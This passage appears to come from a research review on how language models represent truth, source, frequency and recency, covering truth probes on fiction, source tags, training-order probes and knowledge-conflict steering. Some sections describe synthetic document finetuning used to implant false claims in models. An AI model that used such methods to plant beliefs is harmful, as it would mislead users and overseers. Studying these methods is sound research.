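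Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transfer well between real and fictional claims written as plain sentences, so a probe trained on real facts ranks "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" above false claims about the same kind of story. The direction it uses therefore tracks whether a claim is correct about its subject, which for Frodo is the plot of a novel. This fits Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation of truth directions. A text that gets one detail of Middle-earth right will probably get the next one right, so tracking accuracy helps a model predict that text as much as it does for geography. A high truth score is therefore not evidence that any source asserts the claim as fact.

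A truth probe can transfer well to fiction even if the model marks fiction separately, because AUROC depends only on the ranking within each set. Suppose a probe gives true statements about the world a score of 10 and false ones 0, while true statements about a story get 4 and false ones 1. Its AUROC is perfect on both sets, even though true statements score much lower when they are about the story. A model could also record fictional status along another direction that truth probes don't measure.

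*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) may offer a parallel. It trained a probe to separate claims that people in a past era believed from claims that were false by that era's standards. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the truth probe, so a model may represent what is accepted within a frame separately from what is true. The parallel is limited because past beliefs often contradict modern knowledge, whereas the plot of *The Lord of the Rings* has no real-world counterpart to contradict. Perpendicular directions can also carry overlapping information, as Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine shows.

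No published experiment appears to have trained a probe directly on fictional status while holding familiarity constant. Brzezinka's comparison of famous, obscure and fabricated names comes closest, but it includes no famous fictional names, so a probe can't separate "fictional" from "unknown". The fabricated names were also hard to tell from obscure real ones, which suggests that much of the signal disappears when familiarity is roughly equal.

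The known-fiction test shows that a model can report that Hogwarts is fictional, but the model may recall this only when asked, as it would recall the names of the school's four founders. Testing whether a model internally marks every claim about Hogwarts as fiction would require famous and obscure names, both real and fictional. A researcher could train a probe on pairs like Hogwarts and Eton College in identically worded sentences, then test it on minor characters from little-read novels and equally obscure real people. Sutradhar and Roger's list would be a good start for the famous pairs, although a few entries, such as "InGen, the company from Jurassic Park", reveal that the name is fictional. The sentences should not mention whether anything is real, because that could prompt the model to retrieve the answer.

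## Whether models register how often a fact was seen

A claim can appear on thousands of pages without being well-attested as fact, as with the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*. Repetition is a better guide for claims about the real world, but three counts are easy to confuse: how often a name appears in the training text, how often two names appear together, and how many independent sources assert the fact that connects them.

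Suppose a news agency reports that an engineer called Mara Quint designed the Harlow Bridge. Suppose also that every article about the bridge names it five times and Quint once.

| Training text | Mentions of the bridge | Articles naming both | Independent sources for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's article, copied 1,000 times | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 20 independent reports that Quint designed it | 100 | 20 | 20 |
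| 300 articles about Quint's campaign to demolish it | 1,500 | 300 | 0 |

The copied article has fifty times as much support as the independent reports by the first two counts, but one-twentieth as much by the last. If the agency got the engineer's name wrong, all 1,000 copies repeat the error, whereas 20 reporters who each checked the name would have had to make the same mistake separately.

Copying is common in news, though usually on a smaller scale. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% to an article from another outlet. Most groups of copies included only two outlets, but some included more than ten. The real share is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the full collection and the matches for many copies were left out. In a labelled sample,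 matches usually came from agency stories or from newspapers sharing articles with others under the same owner.

### Names and pairs of names

Models register roughly how common a name is. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the published training data of two OLMo models, which totals 7.4 trillion tokens. They asked the models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts.

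The choice of sample inflates that figure. For each type of entity, the researchers kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common names out of 5,000, so a model could score well just by telling the two groups apart. The correlation was 0.51 among the common names and 0.31 among the rare ones.

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and three smaller models. For each fact, they counted the documents in the models' training text that contain both the subject and the object. A simple program that always chose the object sharing the most documents with the subject got about 60% of the facts right when it could choose only among objects that fit the relation, and GPT-J did no better.

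38% of GPT-J's wrong answers appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The numbers in brackets below are these document counts.

| Prompt | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| *La Promesse* was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

These errors don't show that the shared documents caused the answer. Tokyo is also a sensible guess for where any Japanese person died. Kang and Choi found that the 38% rose to 95% for facts whose subject and object hardly ever appear together, but this is nearly inevitable, since almost any other answer then shares more documents with the subject than the right one does.

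In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how often two names appear together from how popular each name is, using questions about films, songs and basketball players. They could not see the models' training text, so they counted Wikipedia articles. With the popularity of both names held constant, the number of articles containing both correlated most strongly with whether the model answered correctly. But in 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did, as when a model names a film's producer instead of its director. For films and songs, models also tended to assign a wrong answer a higher probability when it appeared with the subject more often. Frequent appearances together can therefore make a model more confident in a claim that no source makes.

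### Frequent relations become linear

All of these results concern models' answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for traces of frequency in the activations. They used the linear formula that Lu and colleagues later applied to invented names, ô = Ws + b, which estimates the answer's activation from the subject's. For the instrument that Miles Davis plays, s is the activation for his name at a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model produces "trumpet". To find W and b for a relation, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of it and computed how a small change in s changes o:

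W = average of ∂o/∂s

b = average of (o − (∂o/∂s) s)

The relation is linear to the extent that this one formula also works for other subjects. To test this, the researchers ran the formula in reverse to work out how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", then made the change and checked the answer. The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score. A simpler test is whether the formula and the model give the same answer, but a barely trained model that answers every question with the same word could pass it.

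They then searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for some 10,000 names and counted how often both names in a pair appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once. Across 24 relations and eight points in training, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average count for a relation's pairs. The correlation was 0.66 with the count for the subjects and 0.59 with the count for the objects, so the score was more closely related to how often the names appeared together than to how often each appeared.

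There also seems to be a threshold. The average score exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Average appearances per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, a relation that passed the threshold early in training was already linear at that point. The smallest model needed the most repetition, but three models are too few to show that size is the reason.

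These thresholds apply to whole relations, so they are limited evidence about any single fact. All subjects in a relation share the same W and b, so the common pairs can make the formula work for a rare pair too. A linear relation therefore suggests that the training data contained many facts of that kind, but doesn't show that a particular fact was among them.

A model can also recall facts without representing the relation between them linearly. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's training text. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, although the causality score was 44%. Lu and colleagues, using other models and a different measure, rated the same relation as one of the most linear in their set, so how linear a relation looks depends partly on the method.

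The correlation does not prove that frequency creates the linear form, either. Proving that would require training new models on text with altered frequencies, which Merullo and colleagues say was too expensive. Models are also most accurate on frequent relations, and in the trained OLMo models the causality score usually differed little from the accuracy.

### Estimating what another model was trained on

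If frequency leaves a trace in the activations, it should be possible to estimate the frequency from that trace. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate a fact's count from measurements of how well the linear formula worked for that fact. They fitted it on OLMo-7B, where they knew the counts, and applied it to GPT-J, which had different training text. They also fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo-7B. Both times, they tested it on relations they had not used to fit it.

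The table shows how often each method's estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count. The second row is for a regression that used only the model's answers and their probabilities, and the third is for always guessing the average.

| Method | Object, in GPT-J | Object, in OLMo | Pair, in GPT-J | Pair, in OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-formula measurements | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
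| Output probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average count | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

For the frequency of a single name, the measurements provide information that the output lacks, most clearly in GPT-J. The scores are higher for pairs, but most pairs have counts close to the average, so guessing the average does almost as well. Merullo and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

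Individual estimates can be far off. These are estimates of how often a name appears in GPT-J's training text:

| Fact used for the estimate | Name | Estimate | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Prince William's mother | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry's mother | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |
| Arcturus is in Boötes | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |

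The two estimates for Princess Diana should be identical, but one is 44 times the other. The estimate for Boötes is too high by a factor of 346. The method can detect that a model's training text covered a subject heavily, but is too imprecise to show how often the text stated a particular fact. Even a perfect count would not distinguish the copied bridge article from a thousand separate reports, because it would count names and not sources. Such counts can also include sentences that do not state the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), for example, counts a fact whenever its subject and object appear in the same sentence. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this is usually a good approximation for factual relations, but it would fail for Quint's campaign against the bridge.

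### Exact copies of a sentence

The effect of the number of copies alone is surprisingly hard to detect. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) took 747 sentences from the middle of six famous novels and counted the exact copies of each in the training text of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. A sentence might have 100 copies in one collection and 10 in the other. Nik Khah then tested whether the family with more copies also predicted the sentence better. Because both families were tested on the same sentence, differences in how well written or difficult the sentences are should mostly cancel out.

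The correlation between the number of copies of a sentence and how hard it was to predict was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters. A correlation of −1 would mean that more copies always made a sentence easier to predict. At −0.08, the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation. The correlation was no stronger in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters.

The signal was much clearer for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. Using a small OLMo-2 model's probabilities to tell these lines from versions with a word or two changed gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for ordinary sentences. But lines that are common in one collection are also common in the other, so this part of the study can't separate the effect of copying from everything else that makes a line famous.

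Nik Khah measured the model's predictions on sentences from fiction, and did not examine its activations or test facts. A fact can appear in hundreds of different wordings, and a model may register their combined frequency even if it retains almost nothing about any single wording.

### More documents and more varied documents

Researchers can also control how often a model sees a claim by adding the claim to its training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained it on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model typically began to treat a claim as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and claims that contradicted basic knowledge needed more. These numbers don't carry over to ordinary pretraining,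 because half of the training documents in this experiment were about a single claim.

A larger set of documents contains both more repetition and more variety. To compare the two, Slocum and colleagues used fewer documents but repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. This worked about as well for the more plausible claims. For one claim that contradicted basic knowledge, the share of answers agreeing with it fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 documents repeated about 20 times each. So repetition can replace additional documents when a claim is easy to believe, but not always when the model has strong evidence against it.

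In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. The least varied set only paraphrased one description of the false claim, while the most varied set covered many situations in which the claim might come up. The variety made little difference when the researchers asked models about the claim directly. But models trained on more varied documents were much more likely to use the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

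A direct question is therefore a poor test of whether a model was trained on a claim in one form or in many. Variety seems to affect how widely the model connects the claim to other things it has learned. But part of the gain may have come from the format of the texts, since the least varied set consisted of paraphrases and the other sets consisted of realistic documents.

### Why variety is not corroboration

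All 40,000 documents go back to one description that the experimenters supplied, so the improvement came only from making the documents more varied, not from adding independent sources.

In ordinary text, variety and independence often go together because separate reporters choose different details, but either can occur without the other. One mistaken press release can lead to a news story, a school worksheet and a long forum argument, all different but based on the same source. Twenty weather stations can publish the same temperature in nearly identical sentences, each from its own thermometer. An experiment on corroboration would have to vary the number of sources while keeping the number and variety of documents the same.

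Metales and colleagues come closer to comparing copies with separate sources, but their training experiment doesn't isolate the difference either. They trained a small Qwen model on a stream of simulated news reports in which each lie had one original and ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained only on the first report of each, a difference within the margin of error. However, the training procedure kept replaying claims it had already accepted, so even a lie reported once came up repeatedly. The model also trained only on the sentence stating each claim, so it couldn't distinguish a copy from an independent report. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repetition inside a prompt can also change which source a model prefers, but that is a separate matter from repetition in training.

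No published study appears to have trained a probe to predict how many independent sources support a fact. The closest work is on whether a model has learned a fact. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) proposes teaching a model new facts so that researchers know which ones were in its training data. The existing evidence on frequency can't show whether models register the number of sources, because a probe that detected only how often two names appear together would score well on most facts.

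Labels for such a probe would be hard to obtain, even with access to all the training text. The software that Metales and colleagues used to find copies caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. They also measured the share of names, numbers and quotations in a later report that were missing from an earlier one. The median was 21% for the reworded articles and 68% for independent reports of the same event. But it was 57% when journalists had written separate articles from the same source, which is too close to 68% to tell those articles from independent reports reliably.

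A language model has a harder task than this software because two reports of the same event usually appear far apart in its training data, among millions of unrelated texts. Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward the model for working out that one report derives from the other. Developers can filter out some copies before training by removing near-identical documents, which they do mainly to reduce memorisation. That would cut the 1,000 articles about the Harlow Bridge to one and keep the 20 independent reports, but it would miss reworded copies.

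## Whether models retain where and when they learned something

Counting independent sources may be too hard for a model, but it could treat a claim differently depending on where the claim appeared. During training, it might learn more from an encyclopedia than from a forum post. It might also store information about the source that a probe could read later. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone who read in an encyclopedia that Mara Quint designed the Harlow Bridge may remember her name but forget where they read it.

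### Learning from a tagged source

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, called aliases. Some training texts were questions and answers about an alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Others were definitions that linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model could not know in advance which tag was reliable.

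| Stage | Tag | Alias and person | Answers about the alias in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | xyz, Cleopatra | Always fit Cleopatra |
| First | Unreliable | abc, Socrates | Never fit Socrates |
| Second | Reliable | bgn, Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | qwe, Curie | None |

The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently. But the model later answered questions about new aliases in line with their definitions more often if the definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant, based on 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. It was larger when they asked for the person directly, as in "What is the name of xyz?" They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nothing in the training procedure was designed to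 cause this.

The effect was stronger in larger Pythia models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because larger models have learned more about the people involved. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that an answer contradicts the definition. A much smaller model, trained from scratch on a version with numbers instead of people, also showed a weak effect.

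The effect depended on how reliable the tags were. When each tag came with correct definitions half the time, the tags made no difference. In another version, the reliable tag came with correct definitions 95% of the time and the unreliable tag with wrong ones 95% of the time. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong definitions.

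One result doesn't fit the idea that the model came to trust the reliable tag. The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen, and the model answered direct questions about names better for these than for definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation. The first stage may have made the model learn less from both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. If so, the experiment is better evidence of distrust than of trust. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

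### How a tag could affect learning

One possible mechanism involves gradients. The gradient of an example shows how its loss, the model's prediction error on it, changes with the model's parameters. Suppose g_d is the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. In the simplest kind of training, a small step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

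−η g_d · g_q

The better the two gradients align, the more the definition helps the model answer the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment during the first stage, using definitions they had set aside for the second, and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag.

They suspect this comes from training on small batches of examples, which tends to favour parameters where gradients from different examples agree. The effect weakened with larger batches and essentially disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. But the model's answers also got worse in general, so this test is inconclusive.

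Another possibility is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with the two tags in different places and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. It would then store new definitions with the same tags in the same places, and again retrieve the reliable ones more often.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations for questions about an alias, to check whether the model retrieves the tag when it answers. When the tag came before the alias, which was the standard order, the probes could not detect which tag the alias's definition had, or even whether the alias had a definition. When the alias came first, the probes succeeded. The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag in either order, so a source can apparently influence learning without leaving a record that a linear probe can detect.

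The word order probably matters because models learn to predict what comes next. Training rewards the model for linking the alias to its tag only if the tag follows the alias. The same may be true of ordinary text, where a newspaper's name often appears at the top of the page. A model could use the name to predict the article, but training would give it little reward for storing a link from each fact back to the newspaper.

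### Institutions and writing style

Random tags are an artificial kind of source. Prompted by the tag experiments, Slocum and colleagues tested more realistic ones. They had Claude rewrite the documents they used to implant false claims. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. These changes did not affect how far the model accepted the false claims.

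A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered acceptance on some tests, especially one that describes the claim in highly technical terms. Slocum and colleagues caution that the rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. In a related experiment, they started with poor documents with inconsistencies and unfilled placeholders for names. Making these documents state the claim more directly and consistently helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

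Writing style had a clearer effect when texts in the same training set contradicted one another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as birthplace and employer. Five texts in one style stated one set, and five in another style stated the other. After finetuning Llama-2-7B on all the texts, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. The table shows how often that was the version in the style named first.

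| Styles | Plain test sentences | Test sentences in the style of a novel |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 64% | 65% |
| Scientific report over novel | 62% | 64% |
| Newspaper over social media | 61% | 63% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59% | 60% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50% | 51% |

In the second column of figures, Llama-2-7B preferred facts from newspaper-style texts even when the test sentences read like a novel, so a mismatch in style does not fully explain its preference. This bears on the result of Slocum and colleagues, whose documents in everyday language might have done worse only because the test used technical language. Llama-2-7B also preferred facts from correctly spelled texts 59.5% of the time, and the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size in Pythia models.

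Some of this preference may reflect how easy the texts are to learn from. For example, a birth date may be harder to learn from a sentence that begins "Once upon a time". Even when the texts didn't conflict, the model learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts.

A further experiment avoids this problem by varying only the name of the source. Li and colleagues began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, additional biographies without a named source supported one group's version more often than the other's. For the rest, there was only one biography from each group. The model came to prefer the better-supported group's claims, including those about people with no additional biographies. When both groups had equal support, it showed almost no preference.

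Li and colleagues conclude that models learn to favour features of text that correlate with agreement with the rest of the training data. Widespread agreement could therefore affect what a model learns from a single article. But the additional biographies only restated one version of the facts, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of corroboration from that of copying.

Several differences could explain why tags and invented newspapers mattered while the institutions in Slocum and colleagues' documents did not. In the main experiment, the tags perfectly separated true claims from false ones, whereas real web pages often cite famous institutions to support false claims. Slocum and colleagues also trained each model on only one version of the documents, so no model was trained on both a claim from a famous university and a rival claim from an unknown one. And with 40,000 documents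 supporting the same claim, learning slightly less from each might not change the outcome. Training one model on conflicting claims, some citing real institutions and others invented ones, would be a fairer comparison.

### Training with source labels

Developers can also tell a model where each document comes from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less data to match the average test performance of one with ordinary training.

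Adding an address to the prompt then changed how well the model answered questions. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The model had evidently learned what text from different sites is like. But a trivia site's address may help because it signals that a question and a short answer will follow, not because it signals reliability. Neither this result nor that of *Whose Facts Win?*, which examines preferences among named sources, shows that a model remembers where it learned a fact, because the source is visible in the prompt in both cases.

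Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the addresses speed up training. The model may learn which sites are useful and give their documents more weight, or it may only organise its training text better, without any information about quality. Replacing each address with a random code worked just as well. This fits both explanations, since a model can learn which codes go with useful text, just as it learned which random tags were reliable. Short topic labels, such as "gaming forum", helped about as much. A topic label gives less information than an address about who published a text, so this result somewhat favours the second explanation.

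Quality labels gave mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but rough quality scores did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that more precise scores helped about as much as web addresses did. These scores estimate how educational a text is, not whether its claims are true.

Fan and colleagues also trained probes to predict a document's quality score, topic and author from the activation at its 100th token, or at the last token if the document was shorter. Probes on the model with ordinary training did worst on all three tasks, and training with web addresses improved predictions of quality and author. Models therefore represent something about the kind of document they are reading, and source labels strengthen this. But the model is reading the document during the test. A probe for remembered sources would have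 to use only a bare question, such as who designed the Harlow Bridge, to identify the kind of document the model learned the answer from.

A model can learn to name a source from memory if it is trained to do so. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) put an identifier in the text of each of 100,000 synthetic documents. Each document contained facts about several invented people, and its identifier combined the first three letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". A question about Lora Johnston therefore reveals one part of the identifier but not the others.

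Khalifa and colleagues trained a model on documents that each had a unique identifier, then used example questions about some of the documents to teach it to give an answer followed by the source's identifier. They report that the model had reasonable success at citing the right source when asked about the other documents. This required showing the model several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order. The result shows that a model's parameters can link a fact to its source. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates such links, because web pages don't normally contain unique identifiers. Each fact also appeared in only one document, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can keep track of several sources for the same claim.

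### When a model learned a name

Ordinary training seems to leave a record of roughly how recently a model encountered something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, again using random aliases. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group at a time. They then asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as "What does xyz mean?", and averaged the activations for each group. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction.

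They also trained linear probes to tell two stages apart and tested them on aliases the probes had not been trained on. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Stage | Accuracy against the next stage | Accuracy against stage 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 91% |
| 2 | 53% | 90% |
| 3 | 55% | 85% |
| 4 | 62% | 78% |
| 5 | 62% | 62% |

The probes could hardly distinguish stage 1 from stage 2, but they easily distinguished either from stage 6. The signal therefore seems to fade over time rather than record the exact stage. The effect also appeared in Qwen models and, with a finetuning method that takes less compute, in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy for the first and last stages was about 85%. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

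Further tests suggest that the direction reflects both how recently and how much the model was trained on a group. Training on an early group again at the end moved that group's average to the most recent position. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average towards the recent end. The direction from unseen aliases to seen ones put the six groups in the right order too, so the signal may be related to entity familiarity.

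Recency can't fully explain the result, though. After the six stages, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger trained the model for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, which made them equally recent. Accuracy at distinguishing the first group from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

Models retain a much weaker record of when they learned individual facts than of when they encountered names. In another experiment, every alias appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified a question's stage correctly only about 60% of the time, and this signal vanished after mixed training. Knowing roughly when a model last encountered a name is therefore little help in determining when it learned a particular fact about that person.

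The model could also learn to report which stage an alias came from. After training the model in two stages, the researchers finetuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases not included in this finetuning. The model can therefore use this information when trained to, but the researchers don't claim that it normally does.

### Recency or confidence

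A simpler explanation is that the model is more confident about what it learned recently. A short forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, supports this with an experiment on the same Llama model. It used a linear formula to estimate, from the activation at one token, the score the model had given that token one step earlier. In most layers in the second half of the model, the formula explained more than 60% of the variation in these scores. If the model predicts recent data better, a probe could identify recent names by detecting how well the model predicted them.

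Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger tested several explanations of this kind. They computed six statistics of the activations, such as their length, and seven of the model's output scores, including how evenly it spread its predictions. For each set, they chose the probe's training examples so that the statistics had nearly the same distribution for early and late names. A probe that relied only on those statistics should have failed. For most token positions, accuracy fell no more than it did when they removed the same number of examples at random.

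They also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and matched the examples on how confident and varied the continuations were. This reduced accuracy by several percentage points at most positions but left it well above chance. Matching on statistics from earlier tokens, which comes closest to the forum post's suggestion, didn't remove the signal either.

These controls make it unlikely that any simple measure of confidence explains the whole effect, but they are weaker evidence about how much of it confidence explains. This is because the researchers matched only the probes' training examples and not the test examples, so a probe that had learned some other signal could still have benefited from differences in confidence during the test. They also suggest that recency and familiarity may both reflect a broader kind of confidence that their statistics don't capture.

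Training order also affects the output probabilities of other models. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues for whether one model derives from another. It checks whether the suspected copy's probabilities for the original model's training examples correlate with the order in which the original was trained on them. The test works even after further finetuning. But the correlation appears across many examples, so it doesn't show when a model was trained on any one of them.

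A record of recency could also complicate experiments that implant false claims, because the implanted claims are the last thing the model learned. A probe that separates them from facts learned in pretraining may be detecting how recently the model learned them rather than whether they are false. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger ask whether a model could itself use such a record to identify claims implanted at the same time.

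## What happens when the prompt contradicts memory

A prompt can contain a claim that contradicts what a model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict between context and memory. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* with paragraphs implying, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In another kind of conflict, two passages in the prompt contradict each other. If one article says that Mara Quint designed the Harlow Bridge and another names a different engineer, a model has nothing in memory to settle the question, because Quint and the bridge are invented.

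Models differ greatly in how they handle the first kind. Given a choice between the true answer and the one the paragraph implied, Mistral-7B chose the paragraph's answer 90% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 1%. When Monea and colleagues told the models to rely only on the text, the figures rose to 92% and 28%. An answer that follows the paragraph therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact or failed to detect the contradiction.

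### Where a conflict becomes readable

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for signs of a conflict in the model's activations before it answers. They first asked the model each question without a passage to find out what it would answer from memory. They then added a passage that either supported or contradicted this answer. Most of the reported results come from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answer in each passage with another of the same type, such as one city with another. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

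In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probe did no better than chance in the early layers. It improved from about layer 8 and reached about 90% accuracy at layers 13 and 14. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) later used the same method and reached about 80% at layer 13.

Zhao and colleagues trained a second probe, only on prompts with a conflict, to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. This probe's accuracy rose up to layer 16, so they conclude that the model detects the conflict before it chooses an answer. That order is plausible, but both signals build gradually and their peaks are only two or three layers apart.

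The conflict probe may also detect something simpler, a swapped name that clashes with the rest of its passage, as when a description of Paris calls the city Rome. A probe could learn to recognise such clashes even if the model never learned the fact in question. Testing the probe on swapped passages about facts the model never learned would distinguish clashes within the passage from conflicts with the model's memory.

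Random train-test splits cause another problem, as Yen (2026) found in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. NQ-Swap contains each question twice, once with the original passage and once with the swapped one. A random split can put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, so the probe is tested on near-copies of training examples that have the opposite label. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B, such a split gave 24% accuracy, well below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split gave 56% at that layer and about 88% at the best layer, so the signal within this dataset remains after the correction.

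Yen then tested whether the probe works on a different task. Yen changed one year in each of several biographies and had Qwen break the biographies into short claims. With a neutral instruction, only 4 of the 186 claims that mentioned a year gave the original one. When Qwen was instructed to correct errors, 108 of 170 did. The model had evidently learned many of these dates but rarely used them unless it was told to correct errors.

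At the last layer, the NQ-Swap probe separated the 108 claims that gave the original year from 62 that copied the altered year, with an AUROC of 0.98. But random directions often did well too, with 95% scoring between 0.09 and 0.91. At layer 22, the probe scored only 0.53. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only with two of the three methods of sampling them. So there is much stronger evidence that conflict probes work within one dataset than that a general conflict signal exists.

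### Changing which answer wins

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used sparse autoencoders to change whether a model answers from the passage in its prompt or from memory. They collected activations from prompts where the two conflicted and grouped them by which one the model's answer followed. They then selected the features whose values were most informative about this choice, and assigned each feature to the group in which its average value was higher.

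To steer towards memory, the method reduces the passage features and increases the memory features. Suppose z is a feature's current value, and z_C and z_M are its averages when the model follows the context and memory. For features assigned to the other side, the corresponding average is set to zero. The amounts to remove and add are

z⁻ = min(z, z_C)

z⁺ = max(z_M − z, 0)

If a passage feature has a value of 5 and an average of 3, the method removes 3. If a memory feature has a value of 1 and an average of 4, it adds 3. The autoencoder's decoder g converts these changes back into a change in the activation:

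h′ = h + α(g(z⁺) − g(z⁻))

where α sets the strength. To steer towards the passage, the two sets of features swap roles. The table shows how often models gave the intended answer on NQ-Swap. In the last column, the researchers instead put examples of the intended behaviour in the prompt.

| Model | Intended answer | No steering | Feature steering | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | From memory | 26.6% | 47.5% | 43.7% |
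| Llama-3-8B | From the passage | 42.7% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | From memory | 26.3% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | From the passage | 46.0% | 73.8% | 70.2% |

Steering worked best in the middle layers, where conflicts are also easiest to detect. Steering Llama-3-8B towards memory at layer 15 also immediately made the conflict harder for the probe to detect, and steering towards the passage made it easier, even though the passage contradicted the model's memory just as much in both cases. The signal therefore seems to depend partly on how far the model is adopting the passage's claim, much as a conversation can shift a truth direction without changing what the model has learned.

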